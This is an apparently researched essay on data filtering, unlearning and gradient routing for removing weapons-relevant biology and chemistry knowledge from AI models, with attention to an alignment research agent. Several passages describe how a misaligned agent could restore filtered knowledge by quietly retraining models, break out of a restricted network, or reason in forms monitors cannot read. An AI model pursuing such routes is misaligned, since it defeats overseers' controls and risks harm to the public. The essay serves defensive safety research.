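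|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, all questions | 52.8 | 41.2 | 39.9 |
| WMDP biology, guessable questions removed | 43.2 | 33.9 | 34.7 |
| WMDP biology, answer options hidden | 36.3 | 26.8 | 24.4 |
| MMLU (general academic knowledge) | 44.9 | 44.8 | 43.2 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 76.4 | 76.9 | 75.7 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 55.8 | 55.8 | 55.9 |
| LAMBADA (predicting a passage's last word) | 47.1 | 54.1 | 47.3 |

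The researchers used three versions of the biology test because models can do well on the original without knowing any biology. Someone who always picked the longest answer would score 46%, and three other language models correctly answered 405 of the questions from the options alone. The second version removes those questions, leaving 868 on which scores better reflect knowledge. In the third version, with hidden options, the model rates each answer without seeing the others.

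Random guessing scores 25% on all three versions of the test. On the full test, the strong filter cut the margin over chance from 27.8 points to 14.9, a loss of 46%. Without the guessable questions, both filters removed about half of the margin. With the options hidden, both filtered models scored close to 25%, so almost nothing measurable remained. The results may differ because some of what survives in the ordinary format is skill at multiple-choice questions.

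A low score could also mean that the filtered model had seen fewer exam questions. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered model and a filtered one on nearly 99,000 more multiple-choice documents, which they had screened with the word list. Both models gained about two points on hazardous biology, and the gap between them did not change.

Anthropic's filter had a smaller effect. Chen and colleagues reported that the model's accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, a loss of a third of its small margin over guessing. With an error of 0.4 points on each score, the true share lost is probably between about 27% and 39%.

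The result is modest partly because the researchers chose a threshold, 0.939, at which none of their tests of harmless ability showed a significant drop. They found that more aggressive filtering hurt ability in ordinary chemistry and biology most. A company that sells a general assistant has good reason to stop at that threshold, but a laboratory building an agent for alignment research could filter much more aggressively.

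### Filtering tokens instead of documents

A document filter keeps or removes each text as a whole, so it discards harmless material and misses some facts that appear in documents about other subjects. In the educational web text that Rathi and Radford used, about 77% of documents contained some medical tokens, but their document classifier flagged only 18%. Only half of the tokens in the flagged documents were medical. Models can learn from the small amounts that remain. Radford and others noticed in 2019 that GPT-2, an early language model trained on English documents, had picked up some French from stray phrases.

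The alternative is to filter individual tokens, which Rathi and Radford did in two ways. In masking, the model still reads the medical tokens but isn't trained to predict them. Removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never reads it.

Labelling single tokens is harder than labelling documents. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, to find about 600 features in an existing model that respond to medical content. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. Neighbouring tokens also counted if they activated at least one, so that the filter would catch a whole phrase, such as an instruction to insert a catheter. Running this process over an entire corpus would have taken too much compute, so they used the labels to train a much smaller classifier, which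 reached an F1 score of 0.894 on held-out web text.

They then trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on filtered and unfiltered text. To express the effect, they asked how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as the filtered one does:

compute slowdown = compute used by the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model needs for the same result

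At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained with token removal predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than one seven-thousandth of the computation, a slowdown of more than 7,000-fold. Document filtering produced a slowdown of about 30-fold. Both slowdowns grew with model size.

The 7,000-fold figure is uncertain because it seems to extend the trend to models smaller than any in the main series. In this style of training, computation rises roughly with the square of model size, so the largest model used only about 900 times as much as the smallest. The gap between token and document filtering is large enough that it would remain even if the estimate were off by a good deal.

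The filtered models also scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. When the models trained with token filtering answered common health questions in free form, an AI judge rated their answers about ten times less correct than the unfiltered model's. One answer attributed botulism, a form of food poisoning, to bullying, peer pressure and social media.

When the researchers randomly flipped some of their labels, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. Lowering the filter's threshold can compensate by discarding more text, but the model then learns somewhat less about everything else. The researchers tried discarding up to half of all tokens and found that such heavy filtering harmed larger models less, because they learned more from the remaining text.

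### Code, mathematics and general reasoning

The automated researchers described earlier spent their time writing training code, choosing objectives and interpreting statistics. The tests in these experiments cover only part of that work.

Anthropic's experiment comes closest, because Chen and colleagues tested code, mathematics, prose and MMLU separately. They measured code and prose by perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts a text, and converted it into a score on which 1 means no change:

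score = 2 − (perplexity with filtering / perplexity without)

A filter that raised a model's perplexity on code by 1% would score 0.99. Scores on code, prose and MMLU did not drop significantly. Results on mathematics were noisier, with filtered models doing worse at some thresholds and better at others. How well a model predicts code is a reasonable proxy for how well it knows a programming language, but it doesn't show whether the model can find the bug in a training run that has gone wrong.

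O'Brien and colleagues ran no separate test of code or mathematics. Most scores on their general tests barely changed under the weak filter. Under the strong filter, MMLU fell by 1.7 points, a loss of about 9% when corrected for chance in the way Anthropic corrected its weapons score. But MMLU includes biology and medical subjects, and the overall average doesn't separate them from the rest. O'Brien and colleagues also give the unfiltered model's MMLU score as 44.9% and 45.7% in different comparisons, and LAMBADA rose by seven points under the weak filter for no obvious reason. With one model per filter, a difference of one or two points could be noise.

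In the medical experiment, Rathi and Radford saw no loss on MMLU questions in the humanities, the social sciences, or science, technology and mathematics outside biology and medicine. The filtered models did very slightly worse on general instructions in a single run. Rathi and Radford did not test whether the models could write working programs.

These results are consistent with a k of zero, but also with a k of a few percent. In the earlier worked example, a k of 3% accounted for most of the cost. Detecting a loss that small would take many runs of an actual research task, with and without the filter.

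Filtering the wrong subject could seriously damage alignment research. Chen and colleagues suggest that developers could also filter against misalignment by excluding AI research papers that describe effective strategies for scheming, deception, sabotage or reward hacking. Rathi and Radford mention leaving out material on how evaluators test and monitor models. That may be sensible for a general assistant, but an automated alignment researcher would lack the literature of its own field, and w, the share of its work that needs the removed knowledge, could be more than half.

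### Ordinary biology and the text that replaces what the filter removes

Filtering harms ordinary biology knowledge more than code or mathematics. Chen and colleagues found that over-filtering mainly lowered performance on natural science questions. When Rathi and Radford filtered medical tokens out of the training data, their models scored slightly lower on biology and no lower on other sciences.

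To limit this damage, O'Brien and colleagues replaced the documents they had removed with others that the word list had flagged but the classifier had cleared, such as harmless biology. A general model needs some biology in its training data to help a student with cell division or a doctor with a diagnosis. The replacements also made the experiment easier to interpret. With less science in the corpus, a lower score on dangerous biology might only have meant that the model was worse at science. Keeping the amount of scientific text about the same makes it more likely that the missing facts caused the drop.

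The researchers also tried putting false biology into the training data. They had a language model rewrite the hazardous papers with wrong names, numbers and procedures, and mixed the results into the final training stage. This did no better than filtering alone, and further training on the false papers often raised the models' scores on dangerous biology. The researchers suspect that the false papers still made the models more familiar with the vocabulary, which helps on multiple-choice tests.

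A model built for alignment research doesn't need to help students or doctors, so the main reason for refilling the corpus with biology doesn't apply. The laboratory could discard everything the word list flags, without using the classifier, and replace it with more programming text, mathematics or machine-learning papers. Anthropic's researchers kept their corpora the same length by drawing on a larger initial pool, and the same method would work here. The model would be ignorant of biology in general, which is easier to achieve and check than ignorance of only the dangerous parts. Separating vaccine papers from weapons papers accurately would matter much less.

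A crude filter can remove text that has nothing to do with biology. Rathi and Radford point out that "virus" can be a term from virology or from computer security, depending on the surrounding words, and a list that contains "bioinformatics" will catch some papers that are mostly about algorithms and statistics. The laboratory should therefore check what the filter removes from programming and machine-learning sources, and perhaps exempt those sources from the word list. A broad filter would also leave the agent less able to write the harmless laboratory questions that a jailbreak defence needs.

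### Teaching a filtered model to refuse

A model that knows nothing about medicine may still answer medical questions, as the example of botulism shows. A laboratory would want its agent to say that it can't help and pass the task on. Some earlier work suggests filtering makes this harder. Models that saw less toxic text in pretraining sometimes became worse at recognising and refusing toxic requests.

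Rathi and Radford trained each of their 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse questions from a set of common health queries and to answer ordinary instructions, then tested it on new examples of both. The model trained with token removal refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, and it didn't start refusing ordinary instructions. The model trained with token masking refused slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary instructions almost as often as health questions.

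Their explanation is that the model only has to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Judging whether a sentence is toxic is harder, because toxic sentences are made of words the model has often seen in harmless contexts. They also found a weakness that this explanation predicts. Classifiers they trained on the internal activity of small models with token filtering had more trouble telling neurology from infectious disease than classifiers trained on an unfiltered model. An agent trained this way could learn to hand over every biology question, but probably not to sort the routine ones from the dangerous ones.

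O'Brien and colleagues argue that a filter can remove exact facts, which a model learns from a small share of documents, but does much less about general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to comply with harmful requests. They tested another team's models, which had been trained on data with toxic and harmful text filtered out, and found them only slightly harder to retrain to comply with harmful requests than unfiltered models. The filtered models were also easier to manipulate with a prompt full of bad examples. A weapons filter would therefore leave an agent as likely to try to cause harm as before, but with less knowledge of how to do it.

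### How long the ignorance lasts

Anyone who has a model's weights can train it further on the material that was filtered out. *Deep Ignorance* tested its models against this attack by training them on WMDP's collection of hazardous papers for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, usually fail within a few hundred steps. The filtered models withstood the attack better than those protected by *circuit breaking*, a method that disrupts a trained model's internal processing of a chosen subject. Further training on unrelated encyclopaedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models. A filtered model could still use hazardous facts given to it in its prompt, which matters for any agent that can search for information.

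Rathi and Radford made a similar comparison with a leading unlearning method. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model with token removal needed 13 times as many tokens of medical text as the unlearned model to catch up with the unfiltered one. The model with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as many.

Filtering outlasts other safeguards, but it can still be undone. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) measured what it takes to undo it. Protein language models learn from protein sequences instead of text, and biologists use them to predict, for instance, how a mutation will change a protein. The researchers trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data.

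The filter mainly affected predictions about viral proteins. From the smallest model size to the largest, unfiltered models' predictions of how mutations affect these proteins improved by 0.196 on a correlation scale from −1 to 1, while filtered models' predictions improved by only 0.071. On other proteins, both improved by about 0.23. However, much of the loss was in one viral family, the retroviruses, and filtering hardly changed the largest model's predictions for the family that includes influenza.

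The researchers then trained the filtered models on the missing viral proteins, which restored almost all of their performance at every model size. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on a single graphics processor and cost $47 to $79. The cost rose with model size, so the team thinks it could be a real obstacle to attacking much larger models this way.

Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that undoing the *Deep Ignorance* filter would cost less than $100, since a 10,000-step attack takes about ten processor-hours at roughly $5 an hour. Their estimate assumes that 10,000 steps are enough, although O'Brien and colleagues describe their models as resisting throughout the attack. Still, the computation is cheap, even for a few more runs of the same length.

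Finding the text may be the harder part. WMDP's questions and papers cost more than $200,000 to produce, and real weapons material would be harder to collect than this deliberately mild substitute. The protein sequences, however, are public. Filtering would therefore work best against a thief with some computing power and little biological expertise, and worst against a state laboratory.

A misaligned research agent may be able to restore filtered knowledge by retraining a model. The agents in Anthropic's ten-failure study routinely trained models of 2 to 7 billion parameters, the size range of the *Deep Ignorance* models, so a retraining run on that scale wouldn't look unusual in the logs. An agent could teach the missing material to a small separate model without access to its own weights. To recover the knowledge for itself, it would need a copy of its weights, suitable text and much more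 computation, because it would be far larger than the models it trains. The laboratory controls all three, and the text may be the easiest to withhold if the agent works from a prepared library.

### Model size, test format and chemistry

The largest language model of published size in these experiments had 6.9 billion parameters, and its makers stopped training it once it passed 50% on the WMDP biology questions, without trying to match other models of similar size. Frontier models learn more from fewer examples. Rathi and Radford found that filtering worked better as models grew, but they warn that the trend might reverse if a sufficiently capable model could learn a dangerous skill from the few passages that slip through. When filtered models were retrained, larger ones needed proportionally less text to recover in their experiment, but more in the protein study. Anthropic has since expressed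 its own doubts about filtering.

The tests of hazardous knowledge are also narrow. The WMDP results come from multiple-choice questions with four options. The free-form health questions in the medical experiment are a better test, and the filter worked very well by that measure. But nobody knows how well a score on health questions predicts the ability to carry out a long technical project.

Chemistry is the largest gap in the evidence. *Deep Ignorance* covers biology, Rathi and Radford's experiment covers medicine, and the protein study covers viruses. Only Anthropic's filter targeted chemical weapons, and Chen and colleagues published a single score for all the harmful questions, so readers can't tell whether filtering reduced the model's knowledge of chemistry. Dangerous chemistry might well be harder to remove than dangerous biology. The steps for making a toxic compound look much like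 those for making a dye or a painkiller, and a word list of dangerous substances would miss general methods of synthesis and purification.

A blunt approach for an alignment research model is to remove most chemistry beyond school level. The documented tasks needed little more than element symbols and some exam questions, so the direct loss would be small. The effect on other abilities is less certain, because chemistry shares vocabulary and methods with physics, materials science and engineering, which may help a model learn quantitative reasoning. No published experiment has removed chemistry alone and then tested the model on mathematics and code.

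## How much must be removed, and what an agent can still look up

After its 2025 experiment, Anthropic decided not to rely on filtering to keep its models from helping with biological and chemical weapons. Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at the company, explained why in a post on X. He acknowledged the method's main advantage, that a model ignorant of a subject can't help with it even after someone jailbreaks the model or steals its weights. But Anthropic had not found a way to make a model that ignorant without unacceptable tradeoffs. Wei was writing about a general assistant, and some of his reasons don't apply to a model that only does alignment research.

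### Wei's objection and O'Brien's reply

According to Wei, removing only the text directly about chemical and biological weapons had a fairly small effect on what models could do in those fields. Broader filters gave mixed results. He thought more research might have improved them, but probably only by removing a very wide range of biology and chemistry. Anthropic wasn't sure the reduction in weapons risk would justify the loss to the life sciences. Wei also expected filtering to become less effective over time, because models increasingly use tools to do their own research instead of relying on what they learned in training. Anthropic prefers safety classifiers, which it can update whenever someone finds a new jailbreak.

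The post is one employee's summary of unpublished work and gives no figures. It is consistent with the company's published result, in which a filter narrow enough to keep ordinary science reduced the model's small advantage over random guessing by only a third.

Kyle O'Brien, one of the two lead researchers on *Deep Ignorance*, welcomed the account but wanted more evidence before changing his mind. He asked how far dangerous knowledge had fallen compared with harmless knowledge in neighbouring subjects, and whether Anthropic had used a simple word list or several stages of filtering. He also asked whether it had replaced the discarded documents with harmless biology, which in his own project repaired most of the damage to the model's knowledge of ordinary biology. He did not know whether the tests were textbook questions or long practical tasks written by experts, or whether Anthropic had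 run the broad experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones.

A large laboratory could answer several of these questions cheaply. A commenter on Wei's post estimated that training a 6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens would cost about $20,000. Each *Deep Ignorance* model would have cost about $77,000 at $5 per processor-hour, the rate Maiwald and colleagues assumed in their protein study. Testing at frontier scale would cost far more. O'Brien said that his organisation, EleutherAI, had lacked the computing power to study how the effects of filtering change as models grow.

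Differences in testing may explain much of the disagreement. O'Brien and colleagues mostly measured what a model could recall unaided. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 describes tests of weapons knowledge in which models have search and research tools, as well as long tasks with many steps. A filter could therefore succeed by O'Brien's measure and fail by Anthropic's, because the model can look up some of what the filter removed.

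### What Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed

Another commenter claimed that Anthropic had already filtered some weapons data out of Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, to keep the model below the threshold at which the company requires stronger safeguards. By this account, the model didn't end up clearly below that threshold.

Anthropic's own documents support the second half of the claim. Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards to Opus 4 as a precaution because it could not rule out that the model gave significant help with weapons to people with only basic technical training. The card says training used "several data cleaning and filtering methods", including deduplication and classification, but doesn't connect them with weapons. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) and *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) both list measures that protect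 the released model, including classifiers, monitoring, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and exemptions for vetted users. Neither lists a pretraining filter. The claim about filtering remains unconfirmed, but the omission is only weak evidence against it, since both documents concern protections around a finished model and the public version of the first leaves out proprietary details.

OpenAI says it filtered hazardous biosecurity material out of the training data for an open-weight model it released, using the same filters as for GPT-4o, according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). But O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that no frontier developer that mentioned filtering gave precise details of what it had removed, how much, or how it had judged the result.

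### Who pays for a broad block

Anthropic's launch of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 shows what the public loses when a developer restricts biology very broadly. Anthropic used a classifier to block almost all biology queries and left the model's knowledge intact. It had found in its assessments that the model could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and give significant help to someone developing a weapon. Whenever the classifier detected biology, the system passed the request to a less capable model.

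The classifier diverted people asking what their lab results meant, students learning biology, and doctors with clinical questions. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a revised classifier that reduced these diversions by about 85% in the company's own testing. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, so Anthropic says Fable 5 "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development". Patients and students have regained most of the access they lost, but the remaining restrictions still harm life scientists and any patients who would benefit from faster drug development.

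The 85% figure measures blocking, not how much biology Fable 5 knows, which the update did not change. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it within several weeks, whereas a developer that had filtered the same material out of the training data would have had to train the model further to put it back. Tightening a classifier can also make it block more legitimate questions. When Anthropic retrained one on newly discovered jailbreaks in 2025, the share of legitimate graduate-level biology questions it wrongly blocked in a test set rose from 17.9% to 21.5%, according to the deployment safeguards report.

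### Broad filtering for a research agent

None of these people use an alignment research agent, so a filter as broad as Fable 5's first classifier would be acceptable for one, though not for a public product.

Removing more should also make the filter work better, as Wei implied when he said he expected further progress to require removing a great deal of ordinary science. A model that has learned immunology, cell culture and genetics can use them to work out much of what was filtered out about pathogens, and a broad filter removes those subjects too. Wei added that the tradeoff might look quite different for threats from misaligned models. He wouldn't rule out filtering papers on AI control, the study of how to use models safely when they may be working against their developers, though an alignment research agent would need those papers.

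A laboratory can use a broad filter only if it can afford to train a model on the filtered data. O'Brien suggested a way to avoid two complete pretraining runs. The developer pretrains a single model on filtered data and then makes two versions. One goes straight to post-training and serves nearly everyone. The other continues pretraining on the material that the filter removed, and is available only to registered users such as biologists. A laboratory could build its research agent from the first version.

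Some evidence suggests that a model can learn a subject after pretraining. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, in work with Anthropic on removable modules, took filtered models of 800 million parameters and trained small add-ons on a withheld subject. With its add-on, a model predicted text on that subject better than a model that had trained on it during ordinary pretraining. But each subject made up only about 0.25% of the training data, while the *Deep Ignorance* word list flagged more than 8% of documents. Nobody has shown that a model can learn that much biology late and match a model trained normally. If it can't, the commercial model would be worse at biology, and the laboratory would again have to pay for two training runs.

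It is still uncertain whether even a broad filter would leave a frontier model ignorant enough. Published trends are encouraging, since both Rathi and Radford, working in medicine, and Roland and colleagues found that filtering works better in larger models. In Roland's study, the gap in virology between filtered and unfiltered models widened steadily from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. But frontier models are far larger, and both groups measured only how well models predict text. A filtered model that predicts virology papers badly might still reason its way through a practical problem. The only public statement from a frontier developer about broad filtering is Wei's report of mixed results, which didn't say how large the models were.

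### Information placed in front of the model

Filtering determines what a model knows at the start of a task, but an agent with a search tool can learn more as it works. Chen and colleagues left open how much of the filtered ability a model could recover from information in its prompt, and O'Brien and colleagues tested this. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 abstracts from the hazardous biology papers. An expert would know the answer without help, and a layperson would find the question hard without the abstract but trivial with it. Each model took the test twice, once with only the questions and once with the relevant abstract in the prompt.

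Like the unfiltered model, the filtered models did well when given the abstracts, because they could read the facts they had never learned. Circuit breaking stopped models from using the abstracts, including the filtered ones. When the researchers both trained the models further on hazardous papers and supplied the abstracts, every combination of defences failed.

The questions were designed to be easy for anyone who had the right abstract, so the test shows only that a filtered model can pick out a fact from a relevant passage. Building a weapon would require choosing the right papers from thousands, noticing where they conflict and turning them into a workable plan, and no one has tested whether a filtered model can do that.

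O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model that can search for hazardous information probably gives a malicious user little extra help, because the user could run the same search. A trial in Anthropic's system card suggests that they underrate the model's contribution. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only basic internet access scored 25% on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4, without its safeguards, scored 63%. Even the better plans contained critical errors. Opus 4 had its full knowledge of biology, so the trial doesn't show how much of the gain came from facts in its weights and how much from its skill at finding and organising information.

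The argument also depends on the user being human. A misaligned agent would do its own searching, so the risk would depend on what the agent can reach.

An agent's ability to use supplied information also helps the laboratory. If an agent needs some virology for one task, such as writing harmless laboratory questions for a jailbreak defence, a person can give it the relevant passage for that task alone. O'Brien and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for commercial models, in which only trusted users can switch on databases of dual-use knowledge.

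### Working from a fixed library

Automated researchers look things up, and the agents in Anthropic's ten-failure study normally had internet access. An agent with access to the open web can find much of the published literature on pathogens, so a filter would offer little protection against a misaligned one.

The remedy is to cut the agent off from the web and give it a fixed library of machine-learning papers, software documentation, code packages and datasets. In that study's small test on sycophancy, agents with only a stored survey showed no sign of doing worse, but many ways to reduce sycophancy have already been published. An agent working on a problem that nobody has described before might depend more on finding an unexpected paper.

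The datasets would probably take more work to assemble than the papers, since most methods in that study used public datasets. Someone would have to keep the library up to date, because machine learning moves quickly and an agent with last year's papers would repeat other people's work. The filter built for pretraining could screen new material at little cost. It would need to catch biology within machine learning, including papers on protein models, collections of medical text, and the hazardous papers behind WMDP, which researchers can obtain by registering.

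When something is missing, the agent has to ask a person for it. If this happens once in a 48-hour run and the agent sits idle for four hours until someone replies, the run loses about 8% of its time. It would lose less if the agent had other experiments to run while it waited, and could lose more if requests went unanswered overnight. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that the main burden is the staff time needed to review requests, which would grow with the number of agents.

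A less restrictive option is to let the agent search the web through a classifier that removes any page about biology or chemistry. Fable 5's first classifier was too broad for public use, but an equally broad one would work here, because an alignment researcher rarely needs the pages it would wrongly block. The agent could still try different searches until the classifier missed a page, which it can't do with a fixed library.

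Neither arrangement covers the other models in the laboratory. The agent trains small open models and sends work to judge models, and any of these may contain biology knowledge. The unfiltered model in *Deep Ignorance* answered about half of the WMDP biology questions correctly, so even a small target model could be somewhat useful as a reference. The laboratory could choose filtered target models and have the judges return only scores.

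All of this assumes that the agent can't break out of its restricted network. An agent with strong hacking skills might, and it could then look up material outside the library. Keeping an agent ignorant of biology therefore depends partly on how much it knows about offensive security.

### Working the knowledge out again

A commenter discussing Wei's post pointed out that people worked out every existing dangerous technology at least once, so a sufficiently intelligent model could in principle do the same. The argument applies even to a model without search tools, and it gets stronger as models improve.

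How much a model could reconstruct depends on the kind of fact. One of the sample WMDP questions in O'Brien et al. is about what makes an agent of bioterrorism effective, and a thoughtful person with no training in biology could make a good attempt at answering it. Another is about which mutations researchers observed in a particular influenza experiment. A model can't work that out by reasoning, because the answer depends on how the virus happened to behave. An alignment research agent has graphics processors but no laboratory where it could repeat the experiment. It could run simulations or protein models if the library included them, which is a good reason to leave them out.

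A reasoning model could probably infer more in chemistry, because general rules about how molecules react apply to a great many compounds. A model that knows these rules could propose ways to make a substance it has never read about, though it couldn't test them and they might well fail in practice. Still, this is another reason to filter chemistry broadly. Anthropic has acknowledged that some dangerous abilities may be so closely tied to general knowledge that neither filtering nor removable modules can separate them cleanly.

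Roland and colleagues accept that an advanced model might relearn virology from a large amount of text in its prompt, but argue that filtering would still be worthwhile. The model would have to use computation to read perhaps millions of tokens covering what an unfiltered model already knows, and a developer who controls the model could watch it reading and intervene. Another commenter on Wei's post disagreed, arguing that if monitoring is good enough to catch a model looking up dangerous information, it should also catch one that already has the information, so the filter adds nothing.

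The second argument has some force for a public assistant. Whether or not the developer has filtered the model, a monitor has to distinguish a few attackers from many students and doctors, as Fable 5's classifier does. A research agent is easier to watch because it has almost no legitimate reason to read or reason at length about pathogens, and the exceptions, such as work on jailbreak tests, are known in advance. An unfiltered agent could use what it knows without opening a document, and the first visible sign might be the harmful act itself. A filtered agent would first have to find the material or work it out, which takes time and leaves a record, unless it can reason in a form the monitor can't read.

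## Unlearning and removable modules

Unlearning and removable modules can both give a laboratory a restricted model without a second pretraining run. Unlearning works on an existing model and is far cheaper, but a little retraining brings most of the knowledge back. The developer has to build modules in during pretraining, and they have resisted retraining about as well as filtering has, though only in small experimental models.

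### How RMU works

The best-known unlearning method dates from 2024, when Li and colleagues published it with the WMDP test. It is called RMU, for representation misdirection for unlearning. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, the token's activations. RMU picks one layer and trains the model towards two goals at once. On text from the forget set, the activations should move to a random point. On text from the retain set, they should stay where they were. The formula, as *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) gives it, amounts to this:

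forget loss = average of |a(t) − c·u|² over the tokens t of the forget set

retain loss = average of |a(t) − a₀(t)|² over the tokens t of the retain set

total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

Here a(t) is the token's activations in the model being changed, and a₀(t) is its activations in an untouched copy. The random direction u has length one, c sets the target distance along u, and α sets how strongly training protects everything else. Training minimizes the total, so the activations for every token of hazardous text end up near c·u. Later layers use differences between activations to predict the next word, and this text no longer produces those differences. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026), which still counts RMU among the most widely used unlearning methods, describes the result as a collapse to a single point.

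Li and colleagues also describe a similar method, CUT (contrastive unlearn tuning), which produced the scores below. It has the same two-part loss but pushes the model's activations in a meaningful direction, from expert towards novice. To find that direction, the researchers took the activations on the prompt "You are a novice at", followed by a topic such as bioterrorism, and subtracted the activations on the matching expert prompt. The forget set was the papers behind the WMDP questions for biology, and text from the code-sharing site GitHub for security. The retain set was encyclopaedia text. They didn't try to unlearn chemistry because they doubted that the benefit would outweigh the damage to general ability.

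| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | Conversation (MT-Bench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, before | 65.5 | 42.9 | 58.5 | 7.33 |
| Zephyr-7B, after | 29.3 | 24.9 | 57.0 | 7.20 |
| Yi-34B, before | 76.3 | 45.8 | 72.9 | 7.65 |
| Yi-34B, after | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.0 | 7.11 |

After correcting for guessing, Zephyr knew about 54% of the biology answers before unlearning and about 6% after. Its margin over chance on MMLU fell by 4.5%, while that of the larger model, Yi, fell by about 8%. Two models are too few to show a trend, but the loss on Yi is large enough to matter for a research agent. Three older unlearning methods did worse, either leaving most of the hazardous knowledge in place or badly damaging general ability.

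The MMLU average understates the loss in some subjects. Zephyr kept its scores in college biology and college computer science, but its scores in virology and computer security dropped steeply. Li and colleagues attribute this to the retain set, since encyclopaedia articles don't show which parts of virology are harmless. They had collected harmless biology and security texts, but CUT worked better when the retain set had little in common with the forget set, because similar text retaught the model what it was meant to lose. An alignment research agent could do without introductory virology, but losing computer security matters more because people who build secure test environments need it.

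RMU has another side effect that would be a bigger problem for a research agent than for a chatbot. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* reports that the method is very sensitive to keywords, and that once a hazardous concept appears in a prompt, the activations of all later tokens are distorted too. An agent that opens a file of jailbreak tests will find requests about pathogens among requests about fraud and theft. An agent trained with RMU might then misread everything that follows in its context, including its own code, while a filtered model would only fail to understand the requests about pathogens.

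Several groups have tried to make RMU more precise. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) attributes RMU's lack of selectivity to its purely random direction, and proposes pushing mainly on the features that matter most for the forget set. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes a variant that adapts the size of the push to the strength of the original activations. These changes may reduce the collateral damage, but the knowledge can still return after retraining.

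### How quickly unlearned knowledge returns

Li and colleagues tested whether an outsider could recover the knowledge from an unlearned model, and the unlearning looked robust. Simple classifiers trained on the model's activations picked the right WMDP answers only slightly more often than chance. An automated jailbreak search broke the original Yi model in fewer than 50 steps, but the unlearned version still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours of computing. The jailbreak test used one question from each subject. Both tests assumed an attacker who could read or prompt the model but not train it.

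Further training can quickly restore knowledge that RMU removed. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, trained a small RMU model on just 64 examples of the forgotten material, which undid most of the unlearning. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, compared several methods of removing biology from models with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. They then trained each model on an even mixture of biology and other articles until it predicted biology as well as an ordinary model. The RMU model took 50 steps, or 13 million tokens of biology. A model trained without biology articles took 325 steps, and one trained without medicine, chemistry and environmental science as well took 350 steps, or 92 million tokens.

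The whole corpus contained roughly 137 million tokens of biology. The RMU model recovered after retraining on about a tenth of that amount, which suggests that most of the knowledge was still in its weights. The heavily filtered model had to train on about two-thirds of the biology that filtering had removed.

MaxEnt, a newer unlearning method, did no better. It trains a model to spread its predictions as evenly as possible over all possible next words when it reads text from the forget set. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tried it on a small model trained on children's stories and recovered nearly all of the forgotten ability with 75 steps of training on 128 sequences per topic. In a larger model, retraining again reversed most of the effect. Rathi and Radford likewise conclude that removing a capability from a model that already has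 it is extremely hard.

A thief or a misaligned agent with a copy of the weights would therefore need much less text to restore the knowledge in an RMU model than in a filtered one.

A developer may be able to make the removal last by *distillation*, which means training a new network (the student) to imitate the outputs of an existing one (the teacher). The student starts from random weights and trains only on the teacher's outputs. If those outputs no longer contain any virology, the student learns none, and its weights contain no hidden virology. Rathi and Radford report that Lee and colleagues did this in 2025, and that a model pretrained from scratch by distilling from an unlearned one can match a model trained only on harmless data.

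Lasting removal by distillation requires the developer to pretrain another model, and avoiding that is the main attraction of unlearning. Distillation might still suit a laboratory that can't sort its corpus well enough to filter it, because it can use the unlearned teacher instead. The student would presumably also copy the teacher's faults, such as confusion after a sensitive keyword, so the unlearning method would need to have fewer side effects than RMU.

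### Gradient routing

Knowledge is hard to remove after training because ordinary training spreads it through the whole network. At each training step, the network predicts the next token in the forward pass. In the backward pass, the training algorithm computes the gradient, which is how a small change to each weight would have improved the prediction, and adjusts the weights accordingly. A sentence about influenza therefore changes nearly every weight a little, including weights the model also uses for grammar and arithmetic.

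Gradient routing, a method from Cloud and colleagues, blocks some of these corrections depending on the text. To apply it to language models, the researchers added new neurons to chosen layers and trained the model from scratch, with all the neurons taking part in every prediction. On selected tokens from the unwanted text, the new neurons learned normally, while the original neurons in those layers learned at a reduced rate or were updated in the opposite direction. After training, the researchers deleted the new neurons and trained the model briefly on ordinary text to repair the damage.

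They tested this on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. The forget set was every story that mentioned a forest, tree or woodland. When they labelled all these stories correctly, filtering withstood retraining best. When they left some unlabelled, so a filter would miss them, gradient routing removed more than filtering did. Gradient routing also made the model worse at the other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of routed text.

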